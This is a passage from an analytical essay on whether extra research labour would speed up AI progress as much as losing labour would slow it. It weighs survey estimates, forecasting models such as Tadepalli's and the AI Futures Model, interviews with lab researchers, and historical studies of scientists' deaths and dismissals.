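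One curve may also not cover both directions, because a cut removes people whereas automation adds copies of an AI system. New copies can start with the same knowledge as the old ones, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects the switch from human to machine research to raise the limit on parallel work, perhaps by a lot. But copies also share their mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that a lack of diversity would multiply the pace of an all-AI laboratory by between 0.28 and 0.95.

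These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. So even if we could measure perfectly what a laboratory loses when people leave (the 0.7), we would learn little about what it gains from AI copies (the 0.3).

### Faster or slower people

Faster researchers avoid the parallelisation penalty because the work doesn't have to be divided differently, but they still have to wait for experiments. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but part of every training run consists of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, and Trammell points out that only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten that part. A laboratory couldn't avoid these sequential calculations by trying every possible setting of a model's parameters at once. Even with one bit per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings,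 far too many to store or test. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers also expected experiment time to constrain even abundant AI labour.

The value of speeding up researchers depends partly on how fast their chips can run experiments. Greenblatt imagined a computer that could finish almost any experiment in less than a nanosecond. Researchers could make full use of it only if they understood each result and set up the next experiment within a nanosecond too, so speeding them up would be extremely valuable.

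Kokotajlo and Lifland found a way to quantify the effect of making researchers faster. A researcher who works 30 times faster with the same chips is in much the same position as an ordinary researcher who has 30 times as long but a thirtieth of the computing power per day. So if we know how much a shortage of computing power would slow ordinary researchers, we can work out what faster ones would achieve.

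In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they could work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60 per cent of their present pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent for frontier laboratories, whose research uses more computing power. They extrapolated to 22 per cent for a thirtieth of the computing power, so speeding up researchers thirtyfold would speed up research about sevenfold (22 per cent of 30). (Their formula actually gives 26 per cent, which makes the gain 7.7-fold.) A sevenfold gain corresponds to an exponent of 0.57, compared with their 0.32 for headcount.

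The same method can be applied to slower researchers, although Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't use it that way. A researcher who works ten times more slowly is like an ordinary one who has a tenth of the time but ten times the computing power per day of work. In the Slack poll, the median researcher expected ten times the computing power to make them 1.18 times as fast. Multiplying 1.18 by a tenth gives about 12 per cent of today's pace.

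For the people in that poll, becoming ten times slower would mean an 8.5-fold loss, while becoming ten times faster would mean a sixfold gain. The loss is 1.4 times the gain, the same ratio as in their answers about computing power, where a tenth as much would slow them by a factor of 1.67 and ten times as much would speed them up by a factor of 1.18. The two ratios always match under this method, so anyone who believes that losing chips would hurt a laboratory much more than extra chips would help it should also expect an asymmetry in researchers' speed.

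The figures for frontier research are rougher but similar. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median estimate of the gain from ten times the computing power was a factor of between 1.2 and 2, towards the high end. That implies a loss by a factor of between 5 and 8.3 if researchers become ten times slower, probably nearer 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 40 per cent implies a fourfold gain if researchers become ten times faster.

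The poll's respondents gave quick answers to hypothetical questions, and they were thinking about their own projects rather than a whole company. Changing a researcher's speed is also not quite equivalent to changing their number of chips. Someone with a tenth of the chips can still finish a small run promptly, but to someone who thinks ten times faster, every run seems to take ten times longer, so the true gain is probably below sixfold. To a researcher who thinks ten times slower, every result seems to arrive ten times sooner, which is better than having more chips, so the true loss is probably below 8.5-fold. The poll is weak evidence for a modest asymmetry in speed, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that slower researchers would be a disaster and faster ones hardly any use.

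The time it takes to get started could exaggerate the loss further. SlowCorp's staff have a week to work, and people often need days to get into a problem. If starting takes two working days, a week leaves three useful days and a year leaves 248, so a year provides about 83 times as much useful time as a week, rather than 50 times. Start-up time barely affects the comparison between one year and 50 years, because two days out of a year are already trivial.

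Greenblatt and Lifland suggest either ignoring such difficulties, giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total computing power, or asking how long its staff would need to match a given amount of progress. They also point out that 50 years might be worth more than 50 times one year, because some projects don't fit into a year and a researcher could adapt to having 50 uninterrupted years. Given how people work, they still expect cutting a year to a week to hurt progress more than extending it to 50 years would help.

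That seems right for people who are suddenly given only a week. But researchers who had always thought 50 times more slowly would not start over every year. They would continue each project for as many calendar years as it took, and start-up would take the same fraction of their effort as it takes of ours. Most of this asymmetry therefore comes from treating slow work as if it had a short deadline.

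A limit on how many experiments can follow one another is harder to dismiss. Davidson's logarithmic formula for it, with labour L and experiments E, is

progress per week = log(1000 + L^0.5 × E^0.5)

He complained that a sceptic has to choose the constant of 1,000 to fit. By our arithmetic, even choosing it freely doesn't help the sceptic much. We again count only progress beyond what the formula gives for zero effort. If a hundred times the labour at most doubles the pace, a hundredth of the labour can slow it by a factor of no more than 3.7, whatever the constant. To combine a tenfold loss with a gain of no more than double, labour would have to rise and fall by a factor of about a million. A logarithm flattens too gradually for extra labour to be nearly useless just above the point where losing labour would be crippling. That combination requires a much sharper limit, such as a plateau.

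### Better or worse people

Better researchers can speed up a project even when waiting time limits the gains from faster ones. If a project spends half its time waiting, faster researchers can at most double its pace, but researchers who choose experiments that are three times as informative can triple it. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this point against the common argument that automation can't speed up research more than tenfold if it leaves a tenth of the process untouched.

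*LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* divides the skill known in this debate as research taste into strategic taste, which is picking the right problem, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to attack it. A laboratory with better taste needs less computing power to reach the same insight.

Losses and gains in researcher quality are hard to compare because the obvious changes in each direction aren't symmetric. SlowCorp has lost everyone better than the median, so its best researchers are much worse but its median is the same. AutomatedCorp has everyone working at the level of the best, which makes the median much better but leaves the top unchanged. Greenblatt and Lifland note that if research depends on a few outstanding people, SlowCorp's change does great harm while AutomatedCorp's does little good.

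The main source of numbers here is the survey of eight researchers that Davidson cited, which appeared in full in *Takeoff Forecast*. The respondents were friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they answered between November 2024 and March 2025. The exact median for going from staff who are all median to staff who are all as good as the best was a factor of 6.25. For research taste without engineering skill, it was 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of 4 before they saw the answers.

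The survey's eight respondents were friends of the forecasters rather than a representative sample, and none had ever seen a company of either kind. A more basic problem for the question of asymmetry is that the survey compares two extremes, while real laboratories employ a mixture of people. The answer of 6.25 is the loss from bringing everyone in such a laboratory down to the median multiplied by the gain from bringing everyone up to the best, and the two can't be separated using the survey.

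Kokotajlo and Lifland needed a figure for the gain alone, so they assumed that today's laboratories are halfway between the two extremes on a logarithmic scale. That makes the gain and the loss both 2.5, the square root of 6.25. Because this symmetry is assumed, the figures are not evidence for it. If the best people already provide most of the benefit, the loss could be 5 and the gain only 1.25.

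The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the *AI 2027* forecasts, gives research taste a larger role. It defines taste as the ability to set research directions, select experiments and learn from them. Research effort in the model is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and on computing power for experiments.

In this model, losses exceed gains for coders, while gains and losses are symmetric for taste. The model raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5 to allow for the parallelisation penalty, then combines it with computing power in a CES function with a ρ of about −0.16. The gains from adding coders therefore have a ceiling, but its height is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 2 to 201 times today's pace. Taste has no such ceiling within the human range. Doubling it doubles research effort and halving it halves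 research effort, whatever else the laboratory has.

That holds for the laboratory's overall taste, which the model takes to be the average across its researchers. The model assumes that individual taste follows a lognormal distribution, in which the best one in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median. Few researchers are near the top, so the average is only 9 per cent above the median. Research would therefore be only slightly slower if every researcher had median taste, but more than three times as fast if they all had the taste of the best one in a thousand.

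One critic of the model thought that using an average couldn't be right, because the best people set directions for everyone else and so contribute more than their share. The developers agreed that something other than an average might be better, but hadn't had time to change it. We calculated how much the choice matters, using the model's gap of 3.7 between the median and the best.

| How individual taste adds up | Loss if everyone were at the median | Gain if everyone were among the best |
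|---|---|---|
| Average across all researchers | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Halfway between the extremes, as in *Takeoff Forecast* | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| The best researchers decide everything | 3.7 | None |

All three rows fit the same survey answer, yet they give opposite asymmetries. Real laboratories probably fall between the middle and last rows, since senior researchers choose most of the large experiments but can't supervise every small one. If so, the loss from removing the best researchers would be larger than the gain from raising everyone to their level.

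But this result depends on how talent is spread within a laboratory, so it doesn't show that researchers better than today's best would add little. Greenblatt and Lifland describe a fairer comparison, in which everyone at one company becomes worse by the gap between the median and the best researcher, and everyone at another becomes better by the same gap. The best researcher at the weaker company is then as good as today's median, and the best at the stronger company is far better than any living researcher. They avoided this comparison because it is hard to imagine researchers outside the human range, and because they expect early automation to produce many workers who match the best humans rather than a few who surpass them.

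In the model, taste matters even more once AI systems do all the research. Better coding helps less and less because experiments are scarce, but a "taste-only singularity" remains possible, a feedback loop in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capability take less time than the last. It requires taste to improve faster, for a given amount of progress, than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's choice of parameters, this happened in 38 per cent of simulations. The project has since revised the model, and its forecast dates moved slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

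### Whether many weak researchers can replace a strong one

Forecasts often convert quality into quantity by counting one better researcher as several ordinary ones. A commenter asked Davidson how this could make sense for superintelligent researchers, who might achieve in a month what no number of humans could achieve working side by side. Davidson agreed that most of the acceleration would come from better AI researchers rather than from more of them. He said he makes the conversion only for small steps, where it is reasonable.

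In Davidson's illustration, a researcher one standard deviation better than average is worth three average ones, and tripling the staff makes research 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that every further standard deviation also multiplies the pace by 1.5, so six of them make research about 11 times as fast, even though no number of average researchers could do the same. He called it extremely unrealistic to assume that extra literal copies keep helping forever. He thought the assumption acceptable if most of the "copies" in the model stand for higher quality, and hoped that the two unrealistic steps would roughly cancel out. Using the same factor for every standard deviation, up or down, amounts to assuming that returns to quality are symmetric.

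In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli rejects converting researcher quality into quantity. Treating labour as a single quantity implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, as he does the idea that enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one.

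His alternative divides research into many complementary tasks. AI can then progress in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Extra copies of AI systems don't help with tasks that none of them can do. People have to do those tasks, and their speed limits the rest of the research.

In the model, extra AI copies can raise research capacity only up to a ceiling. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, research capacity can't exceed (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times that of the human staff alone. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, we calculate a ceiling of 5.9 times when AI can do half the tasks, and 366 times when it can do nine-tenths. Close to the ceiling, ten times as many AI copies would add almost nothing, while losing nine-tenths of the people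 would cut research capacity to about a tenth.

A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both parts to improve quickly:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

λ and β are the exponents for duplicated effort and for ideas getting harder to find, as in the Jones equation. When AI technology improves by 1 per cent, η is the percentage rise in efficiency and μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only humans can do. Fast progress on one condition can't make up for slow progress on the other. If the first condition fails, there are too few AI workers to keep up with the growing difficulty of research. If the second fails, there are plenty of AI workers, but they are held up by tasks that only humans can do.

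Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that has to exceed 1. From recent data he estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of the simulations. He therefore found that the supply of AI labour is more likely to fall short than the range of things it can do, although he had started from the objection that numbers can't replace ability.

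Part of the Radford problem remains. Within a single task, the model still treats doing the work very well as equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower cost. That is easier to accept for fixing a bug than for choosing a research direction, where one excellent choice may be worth more than many adequate ones.

The model leaves out experiment compute, so it also can't show when a compute shortage would prevent an explosion. Allowing for such a shortage would probably lower the 49 per cent figure.

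### How much better than the best

If everyone's quality could rise or fall by the same amount, whether returns are asymmetric would depend on how much better than today's best researchers it is possible to be. Kokotajlo and Lifland claim that an AI system at the limits of intelligence would be at least a thousand times better than the best humans at selecting experiments. They argue this because they see no sharp flattening of skill among the best human researchers, and because it would be a coincidence if the best living person were exactly at the limit. They also offer a guess, which they call highly speculative, that in a human population a thousand or a million times larger, somebody would need only a tenth of the resources that today's best researchers need to make the same progress.

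The critic who doubted the value of extra staff thinks there could be little room to improve on top human teams. In his view, people acquire research taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that taste goes out of date as research moves into areas where old experience no longer applies. Even a brilliant researcher therefore needs a steady supply of new results, and fixed computing power limits that supply.

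Returns would be asymmetric if the best teams already learn nearly everything their experiments can teach them, because weaker researchers would do much worse with the same results while stronger ones could do only a little better. The survey counts somewhat against this. Respondents thought the best researchers at a company had more than three times the taste of the median researcher there, even though colleagues have access to many of the same results. This suggests that people can differ a lot in how much they learn from the same evidence, though some of the gap may come from longer experience.

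It is still unclear how far the differences continue beyond the best person. A later survey by the developers of the AI Futures Model provides limited evidence, with 12 responses. Respondents' answers implied that each standard deviation of ability added about as much taste between the 90th percentile and the top researcher as between the median and the top. The ratio of the first gain to the second was 1.01 for a group of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for a group of 100. These respondents therefore saw almost no flattening near the top, but this comparison could not detect a limit just above the human range.

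Returns could even increase beyond that point. Davidson's questioner suggested imagining a person who had memorised and understood the whole internet. That person would approach research in a way nobody had tried, and might easily make many discoveries that were almost impossible for everyone else. Each new AI system that became the world's most capable researcher might have the same advantage. Davidson found this interesting and suggested checking whether the gap between the tenth-best human researcher and the best is larger than the rest of the distribution would predict. If it is, the gains from better researchers could exceed the losses from worse ones.

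Progress could still be rapid even if AI researchers could become only slightly better than the best humans, as long as computing power kept growing. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't rely on superhuman taste, and in most of its simulations research output still rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. But the forecast assumes computing power keeps growing at current rates, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to get its gains from labour alone.

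## What extra labour could do with the same computing power

If a laboratory can't buy more chips, extra labour can speed up its research only by using its existing chips better or by finding improvements that need few experiments. One way to estimate the possible gain is to follow a project from start to finish and see where it wastes computing power and people's time.

### One project from idea to training run

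Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). Suppose a team suspects that its models would learn mathematics faster if their training data were in a different order.

The team first has to decide whether an idea is worth testing. With ten times the labour, it could read everything published on the subject and compare the idea with fifty others. With a tenth of the labour, it would test the first idea that sounded plausible. It would still have something to test, but the harm would come later, when it used computing power on a poor idea.

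Next, the team chooses the size of its trial models, the number of repeats and what to measure. Extra labour would help it find the smallest run that could give a clear answer. A team short of labour would probably copy the settings from its last experiment, and the result might be too noisy to interpret.

Writing the code needs almost no computing power, so with a tenth of the labour this step could take about ten times as long. Ten times the labour could make it much faster, provided somebody checks the work. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to the news site The Decoder. Extra code is also less useful if the rest of the project can't keep up. In a note, METR (2026) guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for AI research as a whole to go twice as fast, because research also depends on computing power.

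Extra people make the least difference once the run has started, because the chips work at the same speed however many people are watching. People can still restart a run that crashes or stop one that is clearly failing. With a tenth of the staff, a crash on Friday evening might leave the chips idle until Monday.

When the results arrive, a large team can check which kinds of problem improved and whether the gain could be due to chance. A very small team might look only at the overall score and drop a good idea.

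Finally, the team decides whether to use the new order in a much larger run, where a mistake could waste more computing power than all the earlier tests used. With ten times the labour, the team could examine the evidence more closely, but it may also need results from medium-sized models, which need chips to train. With a tenth of the labour, a successful idea might wait for months because nobody had time to add it to the main training code.

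The asymmetry seems obvious for this one project, because losing labour delays nearly every step, while extra labour can't make the chips run faster. But a large laboratory has many projects under way and can give its chips to whichever is ready. Extra labour can therefore speed up the laboratory without making any single run finish sooner, if it makes more of the runs worth doing.

### What five researchers expected

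In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a sudden abundance of labour. The interviewees imagined that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much labour. The copies would run on separate, extra chips, and the company's computing power would keep growing at its recent rate.

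Forethought summarises the researchers' answers as a 2 to 20 times speed-up in overall AI progress, and says they stressed their uncertainty. The table gives each person's estimates as multiples of the normal speed. The overall figures come from the times they gave for various amounts of progress. The next three columns apply only to the experimental part of a project, and the last applies to the whole project.

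| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of people and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | Less than for bugs | More than for bugs | About the same as for bugs |
| 3 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | Very large | Very little |
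| 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

Most of them thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said a shortage of computing power was already holding experiments back and there was a backlog of runs. Another expected a breakthrough comparable to the transformer within three to ten years, which would encourage the kind of exploratory work that extra labour speeds up.

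They also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times as fast, but ten years' worth to come only about three times as fast. Researcher 5 expected the speed-up to grow, from threefold over three years' worth of progress to five- to tenfold over ten years' worth.

The estimates for individual savings don't match the overall estimates well. Researcher 5's four savings multiply to at most 1.5, well below their overall figure, while Researcher 3's multiply to at least 400, far above their overall figure of 20. Some of the savings overlap, and the list leaves out others, such as faster coding. The numbers are best read as rough impressions.

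The sample is also small and unrepresentative. Forethought found the interviewees through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviewees gave their answers before AI agents were doing much of the coding at these companies.

In the scenario, the company's stock of chips keeps multiplying and its AI workers don't use any of them. Both features make the answers too high for a laboratory with fixed computing power. The interviewers' question makes them too low as estimates of algorithmic progress, because it covered AI progress as a whole, part of which comes from larger training runs that extra labour wouldn't speed up. If half of today's progress comes from computing power, algorithmic progress must become five times as fast to triple the overall pace, and 39 times as fast to raise it twentyfold.

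In the CES formula with equal weights, a fivefold gain from 900 times the labour implies a ceiling of about 6, close to the one implied by Epoch AI's manufacturing estimate. A 39-fold gain is possible in the formula only if labour and computing power are substitutes, since the straight line (ρ = 0) gives a 30-fold gain. The answers from these five people, all from the same industry, therefore cover nearly the whole range of positions in the dispute.

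Forethought didn't ask what would happen with less labour, but the lower answers imply that dividing labour by 900 would slow progress by a much larger factor than multiplying it by 900 would speed it up. Dividing the labour of a 4,000-person laboratory by 900 would leave about 133 people, each working 30 times more slowly than today. If returns were symmetric and 900 times the labour made algorithmic progress five times faster, this small laboratory would still make progress at a fifth of today's pace. Few people would believe that, even if the laboratory had always been that small.

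### How far each saving could go

Some savings recover computing power that a laboratory now wastes, and these have a strict limit. If a laboratory wastes a share w of its chip time, eliminating the waste multiplies useful time by 1/(1 − w). The multiplier is about 1.1 if the laboratory wastes a tenth of its chip time, 2 if it wastes half, and 10 only if it wastes nine-tenths.

**Bugs.** Interviewees' estimates of the gain from avoiding bugs ranged from 1.05-fold to fivefold. A fivefold gain would mean that bugs waste four-fifths of the time spent on experiments, which is hard to believe for ordinary coding errors. Some interviewees used a broader definition that included experiments on misguided questions. They thought that large runs lose little time to coding errors, because teams usually find them in smaller runs first, and that these errors affect reinforcement learning (training by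 trial and reward) more.

**Stopping failures early.** Suppose half of all runs fail, each using as much computing power as a success, and a careful observer could recognise every failure a fifth of the way through. Stopping them at that point would let a laboratory run 1.67 times as many experiments. Even recognising failures immediately would only double the number. But some methods start slowly and overtake others later, so stopping runs too early would lose good ideas.

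**Efficient code.** Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chips. Kernels that run at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. The overall gain is smaller if only part of the work improves. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power, making one of them 100 times as efficient lets a laboratory do slightly less than twice as much.

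Researchers can achieve some of this efficiency at low cost. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, doubling the speed would take about 70 successive improvements and cost about $175,000. The cost per improvement probably rises as the easy ones run out, and a large model may be harder to improve, but this total is far less than a leading laboratory spends on chips.

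Cunningham and colleagues also point out that some algorithms have become more efficient by several orders of magnitude and may continue to improve by large factors. These improvements come from research, and each one a laboratory finds can also reduce the computing power its later experiments need.

**Choosing better experiments.** The limit here is much less clear. One interviewee thought a few experiments are probably far more valuable than the rest. Suppose one experiment in ten produces 80 per cent of a laboratory's progress. A laboratory that ran only experiments as good as those would progress eight times as fast, but it would have to think of ten times as many good experiments and recognise them in advance. A sceptical interviewee said that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve. One interviewee thought designing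 experiments almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do".

**Smaller tests.** Small experiments are often limited more by coding time than by computing power, so abundant labour would make far more of them possible. Replacing a large run with one a tenth of the size frees nine-tenths of the computing power. Researchers can shrink a test only to the smallest model in which the effect appears, and that size varies from one idea to another.

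The interviewees mentioned some work that needs few experiments, such as better prompts, better code around finished models, and small amounts of extra training for specialised tasks. One thought that a shortage of talent limits this extra training more than a shortage of chips does. Another suggested having huge numbers of AI workers write high-quality training data for the next model. That would also need few experiments, but running the workers could use a lot of computing power.

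AI agents can already make substantial progress on some problems with little computing power. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave nine agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research. They closed 97 per cent of a performance gap in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The agents worked roughly ten times as many hours as two people would in a normal week. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of labour, because the agents and the people also differed in ability and may have used different amounts of computing power.

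### Whether ten times is a low ceiling

In a note for Forethought, Davidson considers a more extreme case than the one in the interviews, in which trillions of AI researchers, each as intelligent as possible, start work today with the existing chips. He finds it implausible that algorithms would improve less than ten times faster, because the researchers could make all these savings at once and also have far better ideas for new algorithms. He argues that a washing-machine factory would gain much less from optimising every part of its production, and it has no obvious equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

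With plausible numbers, making each chip-hour ten times as useful doesn't look hard. If eliminating bugs gives a factor of 1.3, stopping failing experiments early gives 1.67 and efficient code gives 2, these savings multiply to 4.3, provided they don't overlap. Better choices of experiment and smaller tests then need to contribute only another factor of 2.3. When labour is unlimited and experiments are the only scarce input, a tenfold gain per chip-hour makes research ten times as fast.

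But all three numbers are invented, and the savings probably overlap, since a laboratory that stops bad runs early also loses less to bugs. If each factor were 1.2, the other savings would have to contribute a factor of nearly six. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could reasonably argue for a low ceiling and thinks the idea is worth exploring.

His case is stronger for superintelligent researchers than for copies of existing ones. Forethought's interviewees imagined AI workers with the same skills as today's staff. Such workers would be better at eliminating waste than at finding ideas that no person would have had. Low estimates in the interviews therefore don't rule out large gains from much better researchers.

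### The chips that AI researchers use

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers take up some of their company's chips. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its chips to run its 200,000 AI workers. That leaves 8 million chips for experiments, or 40 per worker. Since the workers think 50 times as fast as people, this is less than one chip for each person's worth of work.

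At the one-fifth share, a second of AI thought uses 0.2 seconds of H100 time, which is within Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate of 0.1 to 1 second for a human brain. If the first AI researchers needed ten times as much computing power, the same workforce would need 20 million chips, twice as many as the company has.

This trade-off makes returns asymmetric even when nothing else does. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the product of AI labour and experiment compute, and AI workers initially use a fifth of the chips. If the number of workers changes while the total number of chips stays fixed, the effects are as follows.

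| Change in AI workers | Share of chips left for experiments | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter as many | 95% | 1.8 times slower |
| Half as many | 90% | 1.3 times slower |
| Twice as many | 60% | 1.2 times faster |
| Four times as many | 20% | No change |

Quadrupling the number of AI workers achieves nothing because the extra workers take three-quarters of the chips that were running experiments. Cutting the number of AI workers frees chips, so the loss is a little smaller than it would be from cutting human staff. A laboratory could avoid the problem by making its AI workers faster or better without using more chips.

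More efficient software has the same benefit. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol helped to make itself cheaper to run. The model rewrote kernels as part of a wider effort that cut the cost of serving models by 20 per cent. It also ran hundreds of experiments on a smaller model that drafts text for the main one to check, and the resulting changes made text generation over 15 per cent more efficient. If similar savings apply to the models that do research, a laboratory can run more AI workers without taking chips from experiments.

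Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much computing power now goes to running AI researchers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it doesn't give the share itself. The share can't have been above 1 per cent at the start, or it would now exceed 100 per cent, but today it could be anywhere from almost nothing to a large part of the total. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what laboratories spend on running AI researchers.

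### What idle chips and queues could reveal

The estimates for individual savings support Greenblatt's doubt that this kind of analysis can be reliable without varying labour and observing the results. The largest potential gains come from choosing better experiments and running smaller ones, and a laboratory can't observe how well it would do either with researchers it doesn't have. Waste is easier to observe, so the analysis can put limits on some of the gains even if it can't determine the total.

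Idle chips would be evidence about whether more labour would help, if we knew why they were idle. More labour would help at once if nobody had finished the code or read the last result, but it might not if the chips needed repairs. Busy chips are weaker evidence, because a laboratory can always fill its chips with experiments that are hardly worth running. Even SlowCorp could keep all its chips busy with automated searches.

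A queue for chips is ambiguous evidence for a similar reason. Researchers who don't pay for computing power themselves will tend to ask for more than the laboratory has, so a backlog like the one described in Forethought's interviews doesn't show that better researchers would add little. The quality of the waiting experiments is better evidence. If they are nearly as promising as the ones already running, the laboratory has plenty of good ideas and needs more chips. If they are much worse, it could gain from researchers with better ideas.

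A laboratory could measure how much computing power it wastes by reviewing a sample of last year's experiments. For each one, reviewers would judge whether a careful researcher, using only what people knew at the time, would have made it smaller, stopped it sooner or never started it. If a fifth of the computing power was avoidable, eliminating that waste would let the laboratory get at most 1.25 times as much from the same total, while if four-fifths was avoidable, a fivefold gain would be possible even without better ideas.

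Repeating such measurements as AI agents add to the workforce would also help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026 as researchers used coding agents more. The company's computing power had also grown substantially, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed. Useful experiments per chip would be a better measure, because buying more chips wouldn't automatically raise it.

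Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking how researchers divide their time. If agents took over the coding and researchers spent the time they saved waiting for chips, the laboratory would probably be close to the point where extra labour adds little. If they spent it designing experiments that taught them more per chip, extra labour would still be speeding up research.

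## What happened when research labour fell or rose

Economists have measured how output changed when several sciences outside AI suddenly lost or gained researchers. These events are better evidence of what researchers contribute than ordinary hiring is. A laboratory usually hires when it expects good results, so its staff and output can rise together even if the new people add little. A sudden death or a political purge has nothing to do with how promising the research was, so a change in output afterwards probably comes from the change in researchers.

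### Dismissals and bombs in Germany

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities in one country. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, and bombing in the Second World War later damaged the places where others worked. Losing 10 per cent of human capital (the scientists and their skills) lowered scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction lasted. Losing 10 per cent of physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, but only temporarily.

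A standard deviation measures how widely output normally varies, so these figures don't convert directly into percentages. But people and facilities are measured on the same scale, and on it people are four times as important. If output depended on nothing else and the two elasticities added up to 1, they would be 0.8 for people and 0.2 for facilities. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* fitted the same two values to research labour and computing power in AI, but the match is probably a coincidence, because scientists of the 1930s and 1940s needed far less equipment than an AI laboratory, which spends more on chips than on salaries. The difference in how long the effects lasted may also be only because a damaged building is easier to replace than a leading scientist.

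Waldinger's study supports the uncontroversial half of the slow-company argument, that losing researchers does harm. It can't test the other half, because both of his shocks were losses. A 10 per cent loss is also too small to show how a curve bends. Losing a tenth of the labour lowers the pace by 5.1 per cent on the straight line (√L) and by 5.3 per cent on the bending curve (2L/(1 + L)), two of the invented curves introduced earlier. No historical study could tell these apart, although after a hundredfold increase in labour the pace is about five times as high on the straight line as on the bending curve.

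### When a leading scientist dies

Deaths of eminent scientists provide evidence about researcher quality, because each one removes a single unusually good researcher. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They tracked the scientists' coauthors at American medical schools and compared them with coauthors of living stars, matched on career stage and publication rate before the death. They gave more weight to papers in more frequently cited journals.

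After a star scientist died, the weighted output of the star's coauthors fell by 5 to 8 per cent. The drop took three or four years to become clear, and output did not recover. Output fell by 12.2 per cent among coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the star's. The loss was also larger when other scientists had cited the star heavily. Coauthors who had worked in the same place as the star lost no more than those elsewhere, and the star's connections to funding committees made no clear difference. Azoulay and his colleagues conclude that the survivors lost a source of ideas more than access to money or influence.

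The stars had an average of 47 coauthors each. If each coauthor's output fell by 5 to 8 per cent, the combined loss would equal the output of two to four average coauthors, on top of the loss of the star's own work. Counting a star as one researcher would therefore greatly understate the loss. This supports the view that losing a laboratory's best people would hurt more than raising everyone else to their level would help.

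A later study of the same kind of event, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, suggests a much smaller loss. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked at whole subfields instead of coauthors. For 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, they used an algorithm to find the papers closest in content to each of the scientist's recent articles. This gave 3,076 narrow subfields that had lost a star, which they compared with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

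After a star researcher died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent less in the subfield, but everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the increase outweighed the fall. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

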